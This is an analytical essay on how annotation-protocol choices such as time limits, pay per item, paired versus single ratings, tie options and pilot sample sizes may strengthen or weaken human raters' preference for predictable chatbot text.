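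The students preferred the less predictable story in 61% of their votes on OpenAI's models (GPT-5 against GPT-4o) and 43% of those on DeepSeek's. The paper's 95% intervals include 50% for every comparison. An earlier paper on the same students, subtitled *Depends on Who's Judging*, gives narrower intervals that exclude 50% for GPT-5. The wide intervals are more believable, since there were only seven students and their individual preference for the reasoning models ranged from 37% to 80%. The Llama model was also a tuned version, which may assign high probability to different text than a base model would. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's. The students tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences, so they may have chosen GPT-5's stories for being easier to read, despite the less predictable wording.

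Logged times could show whether each rater picks the more predictable response more often when judging quickly. A difference would not prove that speed causes the preference, because people also decide quickly when one response is obviously better. A designer would have to assign time limits at random to separate the effect of speed from the effect of an easy choice.

Long working hours may matter as much as the time spent on each pair. The 60 pairs came to about 64,000 words. Three of the seven students reported fatigue afterwards; one thought it would have changed their answers, and the other two said it might have. A full-time rater who reads 240 words a minute for six hours gets through about 86,000 words, more than the students read in the whole study. Tired raters may judge more by how easy a response is to read, as people under time pressure might. But by then they have also seen the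 usual chatbot phrases many times and may be sick of them. Comparing the typicality rate in the first and last hours of a shift would at least show which effect is stronger.

### Time limits, minimum times and free pace

A tight maximum time is probably the time rule most likely to strengthen a preference for typical text. If raters have two minutes to compare two 500-word stories, someone who reads 240 words a minute won't finish the first. Raters who know this will skim both openings. A conventional opening is easy to judge at a glance, but an unusual story may seem bad until the reader knows where it is going. The limit also puts more pressure on people who read slowly or are working in a second language, so their answers may differ from other raters' simply because they have read less.

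The same two minutes are more than enough for two one-line jokes, so the limit should depend on the number of words. A generous limit, such as three times the expected reading time, would rarely interrupt annotators and would keep long breaks from distorting the time log.

If a designer wants intuitive choices, it makes more sense to limit deliberation than reading. Raters could read at their own pace, click a button when they have finished and then have ten seconds to choose. This would come closer to Zhu's experiments than a limit on the whole task, though raters could still deliberate before they click. The method would suit stories, jokes and lists of ideas, but not questions of fact, where raters need time to check the claims.

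An interface with a minimum time doesn't accept an answer until a set number of seconds has passed. The right minimum depends on its purpose. A minimum of 250 seconds for 1,000 words would have delayed the fastest student on at least half of the pairs, and some of that delay would have been pointless if the student really can read that fast. A minimum of 100 seconds, or 600 words a minute, would delay only people who could hardly have read both stories.

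If raters must spend a minimum time on each judgment, they can look at something else until it has passed. Even those who keep the text in front of them may not think about it any further, and the pleasure-interest model gives little reason to expect that waiting alone would make unusual text more appealing. A minimum also wastes raters' time when one response is plainly useless, for example because it is in the wrong language. A button for reporting obviously broken responses would let raters skip the wait, but a designer should check how often each rater uses it, since raters could also use it to get through long pairs quickly.

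Letting raters work at their own pace avoids these problems and suits material that varies in difficulty, but it can give the fastest people the most influence. At the median times in the story study, the fastest student could judge almost four pairs in the time the slowest took to judge one. The researchers gave everyone the same 60 pairs, so each student counted equally. If raters could take as many pairs as they liked, a fast reader could supply almost four times as many labels as a slow one.

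Suppose the fast reader chooses the more typical response 60% of the time and the slow reader 50%. The average of the two rates is 55%, but about 58% of the combined labels favor the more typical response, because the fast reader supplies most of them. Capping the number of pairs per person, or weighting raters equally when fitting the reward model, would prevent this. If fast readers turned out to be less biased than slow ones, the same measures would give the more biased raters more influence, so comparing the two groups first would help in deciding whether to use them.

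### Paying by the item or by the hour

Pay influences the pace even when the interface sets no time limit. The students earned $100, or $1.67 per pair, however long they took, so the fastest earned almost four times as much per hour as the slowest. De Langis and colleagues paid participants $3 for a tutorial and about 3,560 words of prompts and responses. Reading those words once at 240 words a minute would have taken about 15 minutes, or $12 an hour, not counting the time spent on the tutorial and on choosing. A participant who read only half the text would have earned nearly twice as much per hour.

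Payment per item rewards raters for reading less, and this matters most to those who depend on the income. In effect, each rater sets their own time limit according to how much money they need. If reading less strengthens the preference for typical text, a company could increase that preference by cutting the pay per pair, without changing the instructions.

Hourly pay gives raters no financial reason to skim, but it gives the company a reason to hurry them. At $20 an hour, the 60 story pairs would cost $36 from the fastest student and $139 from the slowest, so a manager may introduce a quota. A quota of twenty pairs an hour allows 180 seconds for each. If a pair contains 1,000 words, a rater reading 333 words a minute would have no time left to answer questions. A quota is still somewhat better than a strict limit on each pair, because raters can save time on easy pairs and spend it on hard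 ones. Without a quota, raters paid by the hour can stretch the work.

A designer who has to pay per item can at least base the rate on length. If raters read 240 words a minute and take one minute to answer, a pair of stories with 1,000 words in total takes 310 seconds and should pay $1.72 at a target of $20 an hour. A pair of jokes with 60 words in total takes 75 seconds and should pay 42 cents. A single rate for both would give raters a reason to rush the stories, which most need a full reading.

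Faster readers would still earn more per hour under this scheme, so it needs a check that raters have read the text. An occasional factual question about the second half of a response, such as where a story ends, would test whether they had read that far without rewarding them for preferring either text. Comparing each rater's choices with the majority is a poor check, because it rewards conventional preferences and, on material like the student stories, there may be no real majority.

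## Choosing between one text, a pair and a set

A rater can score one response at a time, choose between two, or look through a whole set. Research on consumer choice suggests that people who see options together give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone, and originality may be one of these. Research on fluency suggests that ease of processing matters most when people see easy and difficult items together, which would favor typical text.

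### What a comparison reveals

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those shown the undamaged dictionary offered more, though that difference on its own could be due to chance. The reversal between the two conditions was highly statistically significant.

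Hsee argues that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, while someone who sees two can also compare the number of entries. Hsee calls seeing one option separate evaluation and seeing both joint evaluation. He hypothesizes that people in joint evaluation give more weight to the quality that is hard to judge without a comparison and less to the one that is easy.

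To test this, he asked 112 other students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had excellent grades but had written only ten programs in the required language, while the other had mediocre grades and had written seventy. Students found the grades much easier to interpret than the experience. As predicted, those who saw only one candidate offered more for good grades, while those who saw both offered more for experience. In a later experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinner set judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets favoured the larger one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed many studies with similar reversals.

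Originality may be harder to judge from a single text than fluency is. A rater who reads one story about a lighthouse keeper can tell whether the sentences run smoothly, but not how many other responses to the same prompt feature a lighthouse keeper. A second story gives the rater at least one point of comparison.

Raters who see two stories can tell that the ideas differ, but not which idea is rarer or whether rarity is an advantage. Blair and Mumford's participants and the students whom Rietzschel asked for the "best" ideas could compare ideas, yet they still tended to pass over the original ones. A side-by-side display can therefore make originality easier to see without making raters want it, so raters probably also need to be asked for originality.

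### Why contrast can favour easy text

Wänke and Hansen (2015) argue in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people respond more to a change in how easy something is, or to finding it easier than they expected, than to the ease itself. Earlier research had found that people are more inclined to believe a statement when its colour contrasts strongly with the background. In a follow-up, Wänke, Hansen and a colleague found this effect only when the contrast differed from that of the preceding statements.

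Repetition seems to work in a similar way. Experiments on mere exposure usually ask people to judge a mix of new items and items they have already seen. In *Mix me a list*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009) compared these mixed lists with lists of only repeated items. In the mixed lists, repetition strongly increased how much people liked and believed the items, but both effects disappeared when every item was a repeat.

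Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015) tested visual clarity in *Everything's Relative?* by showing 97 people simple drawings of everyday objects for between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Some drawings were clear and others had random visual noise over them. In the first experiment, each person saw only clear drawings or only noisy ones. In the second, everyone saw both kinds. The table gives average ratings out of 7 across the four viewing times.

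| | Clear drawings | Noisy drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Ease, each person saw one kind | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Liking, each person saw one kind | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Ease, everyone saw both kinds | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Liking, everyone saw both kinds | 4.3 | 3.2 |

In one experiment, one group saw only clear drawings and another saw only noisy ones. The first group found its drawings easier to make out, but didn't like them any more than the second group liked theirs. In the other experiment, people saw both kinds and rated the clear drawings about one point higher for liking. The two experiments used different people, so this is a rough comparison, but mixing the drawings seems to have raised the liking ratings of the clear ones and lowered those of the noisy ones.

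This result fits poorly with a simple application of Hsee's hypothesis. People can judge ease without a comparison, so it should carry less weight when they have one, yet in this experiment ease affected liking only when there was a comparison. This may be because a torn cover is an obvious reason to pay less, whereas a slight feeling of ease may not seem relevant until something makes it stand out.

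The experiments on contrast showed items one after another, not side by side. Raters who score one response at a time also see smooth and awkward responses in succession, so showing one text at a time does not remove the contrast. HelpSteer's raters scored responses independently, and Zhang and colleagues still found a preference for the more typical ones. Putting two answers to the same prompt side by side probably sharpens the contrast, but results from drawings shown for a fraction of a second are a poor guide to how much. Forster and colleagues suspect that personal taste could override such subtle effects with richer material.

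### When a pair helps originality

The effect of a side-by-side display should depend on how the two responses differ. If both read equally well but one has a less common idea, the difference in ideas is easy to notice, and a rater asked to value originality has a good chance of rewarding it. If the ideas are much the same but one response has smoother wording, the display mainly draws attention to the wording, and raters are likely to prefer the more typical response.

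In many real pairs, one response has an unusual idea in slightly awkward prose and the other has a familiar idea in polished prose. The wording of the question probably matters most for these pairs. When asked "Which do you like more?", raters tend to go by feeling and favour the polished response. A question about the main idea gives them a reason to judge the idea separately from the prose. They also need enough time to read both responses to the end.

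For stories and jokes, a designer could therefore pair responses that are about equally easy to read, for example by matching their surprise scores. Raters would then have less chance to favor the smoother response. But analysts estimate the typicality weight α from pairs that differ in typicality, so matched pairs contain almost no information about it. The dataset would also need some unmatched pairs, and any bias in those would still affect the labels.

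### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reports an early experiment on stories with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers were better at judging a model's text when they saw it alongside a human-written one, which helped them calibrate their ratings.

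A human-written story was a natural standard in 2021, when models wrote much worse stories than they do now. Today the same display might make the human story look clumsy beside a polished model story. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, non-experts rated model-written stories as more creative than stories by members of the public.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared separate scores with direct choices for the same responses. Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model, wrote five responses to each prompt. People scored single responses from 1 to 7, and in a separate task chose between two responses or marked them as equal. The researchers converted the scores into preferences by treating the higher-scored response as preferred and equal scores as a tie. These converted preferences disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 comparisons.

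That figure may overstate the difference between the two methods. It counts a disagreement whenever one method gives a tie and the other a winner, and ties in the scores were probably common, since about 80% of scores were above 4 and people often gave a 7. Direct choices also varied between people. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, even with half credit when only one side chose "equal". Conflicting labels were more common for responses that people saw as close in quality. Some of the 58% is therefore ordinary inconsistency about near-equal responses, but the study doesn't show how much.

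In the examples that Bansal and colleagues examined, people gave higher scores to denser responses when they saw them alone, but preferred the more accurate response in a direct comparison. This suggests that people notice different things in the two settings, which fits Hsee's hypothesis. A false statement in smooth prose is easy to miss until another response contradicts it. In such cases, showing a pair could reduce the advantage of fluent text, unless both responses make the same mistake.

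The evaluation method also affected which model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca responses. When people evaluated the results by choosing, the version based on choices led ordinary Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the version based on scores led it by 5.3. When people evaluated them by scoring, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively. If a designer switches to pairs and then also tests the tuned model with pairs, part of any improvement may therefore come from using the same method twice.

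### Lawyers with rubrics and lawyers with pairs

More recently, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *JudgmentBench* how well each method recovered an intended order of quality. They used 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as drafting a transaction checklist or preparing questions for jurors. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers created the levels by instructing the model to show more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance.

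The 51 lawyers who took part had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three documents, one from each level, and either scored all three with a rubric (a list of specific criteria that legal experts had written for the task) or chose the better document in each possible pair. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from one task to the next.

| | Rubric scores | Choices between pairs |
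|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Higher-level document came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The difference of 12.7 percentage points between the two methods has a 95% interval from 6.7 to 18.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlations differ far more because Yang and colleagues first combined all the lawyers' judgments on a task, which averages out individual errors. With only three levels, swapping two neighbours also lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. For a designer who collects a single label per pair, the relevant figure is therefore the 66.9%, which means that about one choice in three went against the intended order.

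The rubrics did badly partly because they captured few differences. When the researchers compared two documents on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, so better rubrics might have done better. Judging by the times, the lawyers also skipped less of the text when using rubrics. At an ordinary reading speed, 1.92 minutes is enough to read about 460 words, but in half of the pairs one document was at least 596 words longer than the other. Lawyers saw each document in two pairs, so they didn't have to read everything afresh, but many must still have skimmed.

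Length was the easiest difference to see, and the higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a rater who skimmed could usually pick it by length alone. Length fits Hsee's description of a feature that is hard to judge alone, because a lawyer looking at one memo may not know how long it ought to be but can easily see which of two memos is longer.

Yang and colleagues tested the influence of length by inviting lawyers back to judge pairs they had seen before. The excellent document in each pair stayed the same. The other document had been shorter, and the model rewrote it to be longer than the excellent one by about the same amount. Twelve lawyers made 300 such judgments.

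| Pair | Excellent document preferred, original lengths | Excellent document preferred, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers separated the influence of length, L, from that of everything else, Q, with a simple model:

original win rate = 50% + Q + L

reversed win rate = 50% + Q − L

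Half the difference between the two win rates gives an L of 13.3 percentage points. Their average is 57.0%, so Q is 7.0 points. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage was associated with length, and they would have won 57% of the time if lengths had been equal. The share of the advantage associated with everything else is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 57%.

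The model depends on the assumption that reversing the lengths changed nothing else. The new documents may have contained more useful analysis, which would have given the lawyers good reason to change their minds, or padding may have made the documents worse. Length alone also doesn't neatly explain the pattern, because lawyers were no more likely to choose the higher-level document when the original gap in length was larger. They may have responded to which document was longer but not to the size of the gap.

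Yang and colleagues did not measure how probable the documents were, so the experiment can't show whether pairs strengthen or weaken typicality bias. It does show that a method can recover an intended order well with help from a feature that correlates with quality but isn't part of it. That feature was length in this experiment, and smooth wording could have the same effect. A company that adopts pairs because they agree better with its own ranking should check whether they still agree better when the better response is shorter or less polished.

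A rubric has the opposite weakness. It can keep raters focused on the content of a response, but it gives no points for strengths its writers didn't think of, which is a serious drawback for original work. Smooth prose can also still raise scores, because raters' overall impression tends to affect their scores on individual criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to inform a comparison instead of adding up its points. For factual prompts, that could mean asking raters to check a few claims in each response before they choose.

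### Several responses from the same model

Annotators need to see more than a pair of texts to notice that a model keeps telling the same story. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) compared an ordinary tuned Llama model with a version they had trained to write more like a base model in places. For each of 50 prompts, the annotators, three students with backgrounds in language technology and related fields, saw five short stories from each version side by side. They preferred the retrained version's stories for creativity in 70.3% of comparisons and for diversity in 57.4%.

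One prompt asked for a story about being the only person who remembers yesterday. Four of the ordinary model's five stories begin with "I woke up to an eerie silence", and in the fifth the narrator wakes up to an empty city. The retrained model also used the phrase once. If raters had seen one story from each model, only 4 of the 25 possible pairs would have contained the phrase twice. In most of the other pairs, it would have appeared only once and looked like a good way to begin.

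Raters can only object to repetition they see, and they are more likely to see it in a larger set than in a pair. Suppose 30% of a model's stories share an opening. The chance that two of its stories both have it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In a set of five, the chance that at least two have it is 47%.

The study had no group that judged single stories, so it can't show that the display caused the preference for the retrained model. On the 14 prompts that all three annotators judged, they agreed well about creativity (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and moderately about diversity (0.42). Their agreement about quality was slightly below chance (−0.17), and the researchers left those judgments out. They suspect that the small number of prompts caused the low agreement. Giving one verdict on the quality of five stories may also be hard when some are good and others are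 not.

Raters can read ten five-sentence stories quickly, but ten 500-word stories would take them about 20 minutes. To save time, an interface could show two responses in full and only the first lines of several others to the same prompt. Raters could then spot a repeated opening, but not a repeated plot. No one seems to have tested this design.

A set can also change how raters judge each response. If a designer shows five stories and asks for the best one, raters who have read four stories with eerie silences may pick the fifth because it is different. That helps if the fifth story is good, but a garbled story also stands out. Findings about pairs may not hold for sets. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the reversals that researchers usually find with two.

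### Order, formatting and legibility

Some raters may favour whichever response is on the left or comes first. If the interface always puts the newer model's response there, and the newer model writes more typical text, an analyst can't separate a preference for the position from a preference for the text. Assigning positions at random solves this, as Sahu and colleagues did with their two groups of stories. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its answer changed. This works less well with human raters, who would often remember their first answer.

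The order of items also matters if contrast affects text as it affects statements and drawings. An average response would seem smoother after an awkward one than after a polished one. Giving each rater a different random order prevents the same responses from benefiting every time.

Formatting is harder to deal with because it is partly a feature of the response. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding by Clark and colleagues that crowdworkers tend to judge text by its form more than its content. Chatbots often mark headings, bold words and lists with symbols such as asterisks. Some interfaces convert these symbols into formatting, but others display them as they are, which makes a heavily formatted response look worse than it would to a user.

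If users will see the formatting, raters should see it in the same form. To measure α, however, a designer could remove the formatting from both responses, because a preference for neat headings may otherwise be mistaken for a preference for probable text. The analyst would then have to calculate the surprise scores from the plain versions that raters read.

Above all, the two responses need to be equally legible. The experiments on contrast suggest that a pale typeface has little effect on raters' preferences if every response uses it, though it may tire them. A difference in legibility between the two responses is more harmful. The interface might put one response in a narrower column, display it in a typeface meant for code, or hide its second half until the rater scrolls. Raters may then mistake the difficulty of reading that response for a fault in the writing.

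### Whether to allow ties

Raters who see no real difference between two responses still have to choose one if the interface has no tie option. They may pick at random, or they may pick the response that feels slightly easier to read. In the second case, the more typical response gets the label because of a feeling too weak to count as a preference. A tie option lets these raters report that they have no preference.

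The effect on the typicality rate depends on how an analyst counts ties. Suppose raters see no difference in 40 of 100 pairs and have a clear preference in the other 60, choosing the more typical response in 36 of those 60, or 60%.

| What raters do with the 40 near-equal pairs if they must choose | Rate with a forced choice | Rate with ties left out | Rate with each tie counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
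| Choose the more typical response 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Choose at random | 56% | 60% | 56% |

In the first row, the tie option removed some biased labels, but an analyst who leaves out the ties would see no change. In the second row, leaving them out makes it look as if the tie option strengthened the preference. Counting each tie as half a choice for each response gives the right answer in both rows. Yang and colleagues counted tied rubric scores this way.

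For training, Bansal and colleagues discarded pairs that GPT-3.5 had marked as equal, because their reward model could not learn from them. Ties therefore cost money without adding the usual preference labels, and a rater in a hurry may mark difficult pairs as ties to avoid judging them. Difficult pairs often include unusual responses that take effort to understand. If raters mark many of these pairs as ties, the remaining labels will come mostly from pairs in which the better response was obvious. A designer who allows ties should check which kinds of response raters mark as tied.

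### Meeting the same phrase all day

A stock phrase can become more appealing or more annoying as a session goes on. The experiments by Dechêne and colleagues suggest that the mix of responses matters. If every response opens with "Great question!", the phrase gives none of them an advantage. If only some do, it can become familiar and still distinguish one response from another. Repetition raised liking in the experiments under these conditions.

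The appeal of familiar text may not carry over between kinds of prompt. In *Eliminating the mere exposure effect through changes in context*, people repeatedly saw faces and shapes, each paired with a particular nonsense word. They later preferred the familiar faces and shapes to new ones, but rearranging the pairs or introducing a new word disrupted the preference. Similarly, a rater who has come to like a cheerful opening in answers about cooking may not like it in an answer about a bereavement.

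Raters may eventually tire of a repeated phrase. In Van den Bergh and Vrana's experiment, liking had dropped after 27 exposures when the repetition was obvious. If 30% of responses share an opening, a rater has seen it about 27 times after 45 pairs, which may be less than a day's work. The experiment didn't use chatbot prose, so 27 is not a threshold for raters, but their reaction could change within a single session.

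A designer can make the repetition more or less obvious by changing the order in which raters see the pairs. If a rater judges all the pairs for one prompt in a row, similar openings appear close together, much as they would in a set. Mixing the prompts spreads those openings out and makes them easier to overlook. Mixing seems better when the labels should reflect how a user reacts to a single answer, because most users don't read twenty answers to the same request. Grouping by prompt is better suited to projects where raters should notice what a model overuses. But raters will then judge the first response with a given opening more kindly than the tenth, so the order within each group has to differ between raters.

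## Testing a protocol before and during collection

To learn how a new question or time limit changes raters' choices, a designer has to try it on real pairs. A randomised pilot assigns raters at random to the old or new protocol, so a difference in their choices larger than chance would produce must come from the protocols, not the raters.

### Setting up the pilot

The designer first chooses one set of response pairs for both groups to judge. Independent readers check every response for faults and pair responses of similar quality. They also read a dozen or more responses to each prompt and score how unusual each response's main idea is. The analyst calculates all surprise scores with the same base model. Zhang and colleagues got higher typicality rates with larger base models, so switching models between the pilot and the main collection could look like a change in the raters.

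Next, the researchers randomly assign each rater to one protocol for the whole pilot, since habits from one protocol can carry over into another. The two protocols should differ in only one element. If the new one has a new question and a longer time limit, the pilot can't show which change affected the ratings.

A designer can test two elements at once with a factorial design, which combines each version of one element with each version of the other. For example, two questions and two time rules make four groups. Half the raters get each question and half get each time rule, so every rater counts in both comparisons. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, the plan for a trial with five components, calculates that 512 participants are enough for a factorial experiment that runs only some of the combinations. Five separate experiments would need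 2,560.

The saving applies to the average effect of each element. Testing whether two elements work better together, such as a question about originality and a side-by-side display, requires comparing two differences. Detecting a gap between those differences takes four times as many raters as detecting an average effect of the same size.

The main outcome is the typicality rate, the share of pairs in which raters prefer the more probable response, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose the rate is 56% under the old protocol, and the new one is so confusing that half of its raters answer at random. Those raters choose the typical response 50% of the time and the others still choose it 56% of the time, so the overall rate falls to 53%. The preference for typical text, measured as the excess over 50%, would appear to have halved only because half of the labels were random.

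The pilot therefore needs other measures. Pairs in which one response contains a planted error show whether raters still read carefully. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, used a check question with a verifiable answer for this purpose. Agreement between raters on the same pair should not drop much. The independent readers' originality scores show whether raters who chose less typical text were picking more unusual ideas or just clumsier sentences. Raters should also report how satisfied they are with their choices, since people who had to pick creative ideas were less satisfied with theirs.

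Logged times are harder to interpret. De Langis and colleagues found that participants agreed less on pairs with long reading times and more on pairs that they re-read, so a protocol that slows raters down may not make them more careful. The researchers also discarded the 1.9% of trials in which a participant had looked at fewer than 10% of the words. A designer should set an exclusion rule like this before the pilot begins and apply it to both groups.

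### How many judgments the pilot needs

Suppose the old protocol has a typicality rate of 56% and the designer wants to detect a fall to 53%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

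The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.56 and 0.53, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4955 / 0.0009, or about 4,300 judgments in each group. A fall to 50% would need about 1,100, because doubling the difference cuts the number to roughly a quarter. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that accepted a 10% risk of false alarms to avoid rejecting useful components too early. Accepting that risk here would lower the 4,300 to about 3,400.

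The formula treats every judgment as independent, but each rater judges many pairs and brings the same taste to all of them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one rater's choices are. To allow for it, the designer multiplies the number of judgments by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of pairs per rater. The table assumes an ICC of 0.02, which is a guess.

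| Pairs per rater | Design effect | Judgments per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 5,100 | 510 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 8,600 | 171 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 21,500 | 108 |

At an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.02, having each rater judge 50 pairs roughly doubles the required number of judgments. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* points out that even a low correlation can matter when each cluster is large. At this ICC, a rater adds no more information than 50 independent judgments would, however many pairs they judge.

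Analysts who ignore which rater gave each rating get p-values that are too small. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real safety ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one of them deliberately made worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a comparison of accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it. In another dataset, the same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on some measures.

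Using the same pairs in both groups reduces the number needed. In some pairs the typical response is plainly better, and most raters choose it under any instructions. If each group had its own pairs, one might get more of these by chance. Sharing the pairs removes that difference. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the gain depends on how strongly the two sets of judgments vary together. In their machine translation data, evaluating both systems on the same texts was generally more efficient.

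For a pilot, let c be the correlation between two raters' choices on the same pair, and let k raters in each group judge each pair. If the new protocol shifts every pair about equally, the design effects are:

separate pairs: 1 + (m − 1) × ICC + (k − 1) × c

shared pairs: 1 + (m − 1) × ICC − c

If two raters agree on 65% of pairs, c is about 0.3. With 50 pairs per rater and five raters per pair, the design effect is 3.18 if the groups judge separate pairs and 1.68 if they judge the same ones. Sharing pairs therefore nearly halves the judgments each group needs, from 13,700 to 7,300. But if raters agree on only 51.9% of pairs, as the students who compared stories did, c is about 0.04 and sharing saves only about 9% of the judgments.

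At the pay rates worked out earlier, 7,300 judgments per group would cost about $25,000 in total for pairs of 500-word stories and $6,100 for pairs of short jokes. Giving each rater five pairs with planted errors would add about 730 judgments per group, roughly enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

A trial run with perhaps 20 raters can give rough estimates of the ICC, the agreement, the time per pair and the dropout rate. It can't show how far the typicality rate will fall. Naqvi and colleagues warn against planning a study around the effect seen in a small pilot. They also treat published effects as upper limits, because significant effects from small studies tend to be overestimates. The designer should instead plan around the smallest fall that would justify the cost of the new protocol.

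### Checking whether raters contradict themselves

A rater with a real preference should usually give the same answer when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that many labels fail this standard because people answer questions on which they have no opinion. They recommend showing raters the same item again later, rewording it without changing its meaning, and reversing the order of the two responses.

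Raters sometimes contradicted themselves in two existing datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart from the same person. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) differed by that much. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

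Both percentages probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, and in the others people may have had good reason to give different scores. When the researchers widened the pool to about 44,000 pairs, the share rose to 55%, perhaps because the larger pool included many more pairs with different responses. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them, one request was more harmful than the other.

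The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons on these pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average score for the reactor requests also differed by 15 points between the two wordings, which suggests that wording mattered. For a question about security research, the share was 22% but the averages were almost the same, which looks more like inconsistent scoring than an effect of wording. A designer who uses reworded items therefore also needs exact repeats, to measure how often raters change their scores when the wording stays the same.

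Inattention would be a simpler explanation for the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions also occur among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that the contradictions vary with wording and content. The second point is weaker, because the researchers classified contradictions partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were almost bound to end up among the cases without a real preference. Raters who don't care how a chatbot greets them may also score greetings carelessly. The label is of little use in either case, but shorter sessions may help inattentive raters, while those without a preference need a tie option or more meaningful prompts.

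Raters also change their choices between two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The paper dropped the slight preferences from its later analysis because they were inconsistent. Dropping them would be a mistake in a study of typicality bias, because typicality is most likely to decide the choice when a rater sees little difference between the responses.

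*LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its data into random halves and found that overall preferences had a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A group's typicality rate can likewise be reliable even when one rater's label is weak evidence about a particular pair.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. A rater with 50 pairs would see about three or four repeats. That is enough to compare two groups of raters, but assessing one person takes at least 15 to 20 repeats by their estimate. At 8%, a rater would reach 15 only after about 190 pairs. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asked people how a robot should behave, repeated the same 20 scenarios for everyone and gave more weight to people who answered consistently.

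Removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters can change whose tastes the data represent. In PluriHarms, people whose scores varied less within a topic rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Excluding the less consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For preference pairs, a rater who always picks the smoother response would pass every consistency check. An analyst should therefore check how removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would change the typicality rate before doing so.

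### Signs that a protocol is going wrong

| Problem | Sign | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Odd but poor texts win | Raters choose incoherent responses in test pairs, and independent readers find more faults in the preferred texts | State more firmly that a response must make sense |
| Raters echo the guideline | Their written reasons repeat its words without naming anything in the text | Ask which part of the text decided the choice |
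| Correctness falls | Raters miss more planted errors, especially in unusual responses | Ask for originality only when the prompt calls for invention |
| Agreement collapses | Raters agree less on the same pair, and more of them change their answers on repeats | Simplify the question and add varied examples |
| The effect fades over weeks | On a recurring set of pairs, the typicality rate returns to its old level | Repeat the training and shorten assignments |

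Odd but poor texts are more likely to win if the designer raises the sampling temperature to produce unusual responses. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research that links higher temperature more strongly to incoherence than to novelty.

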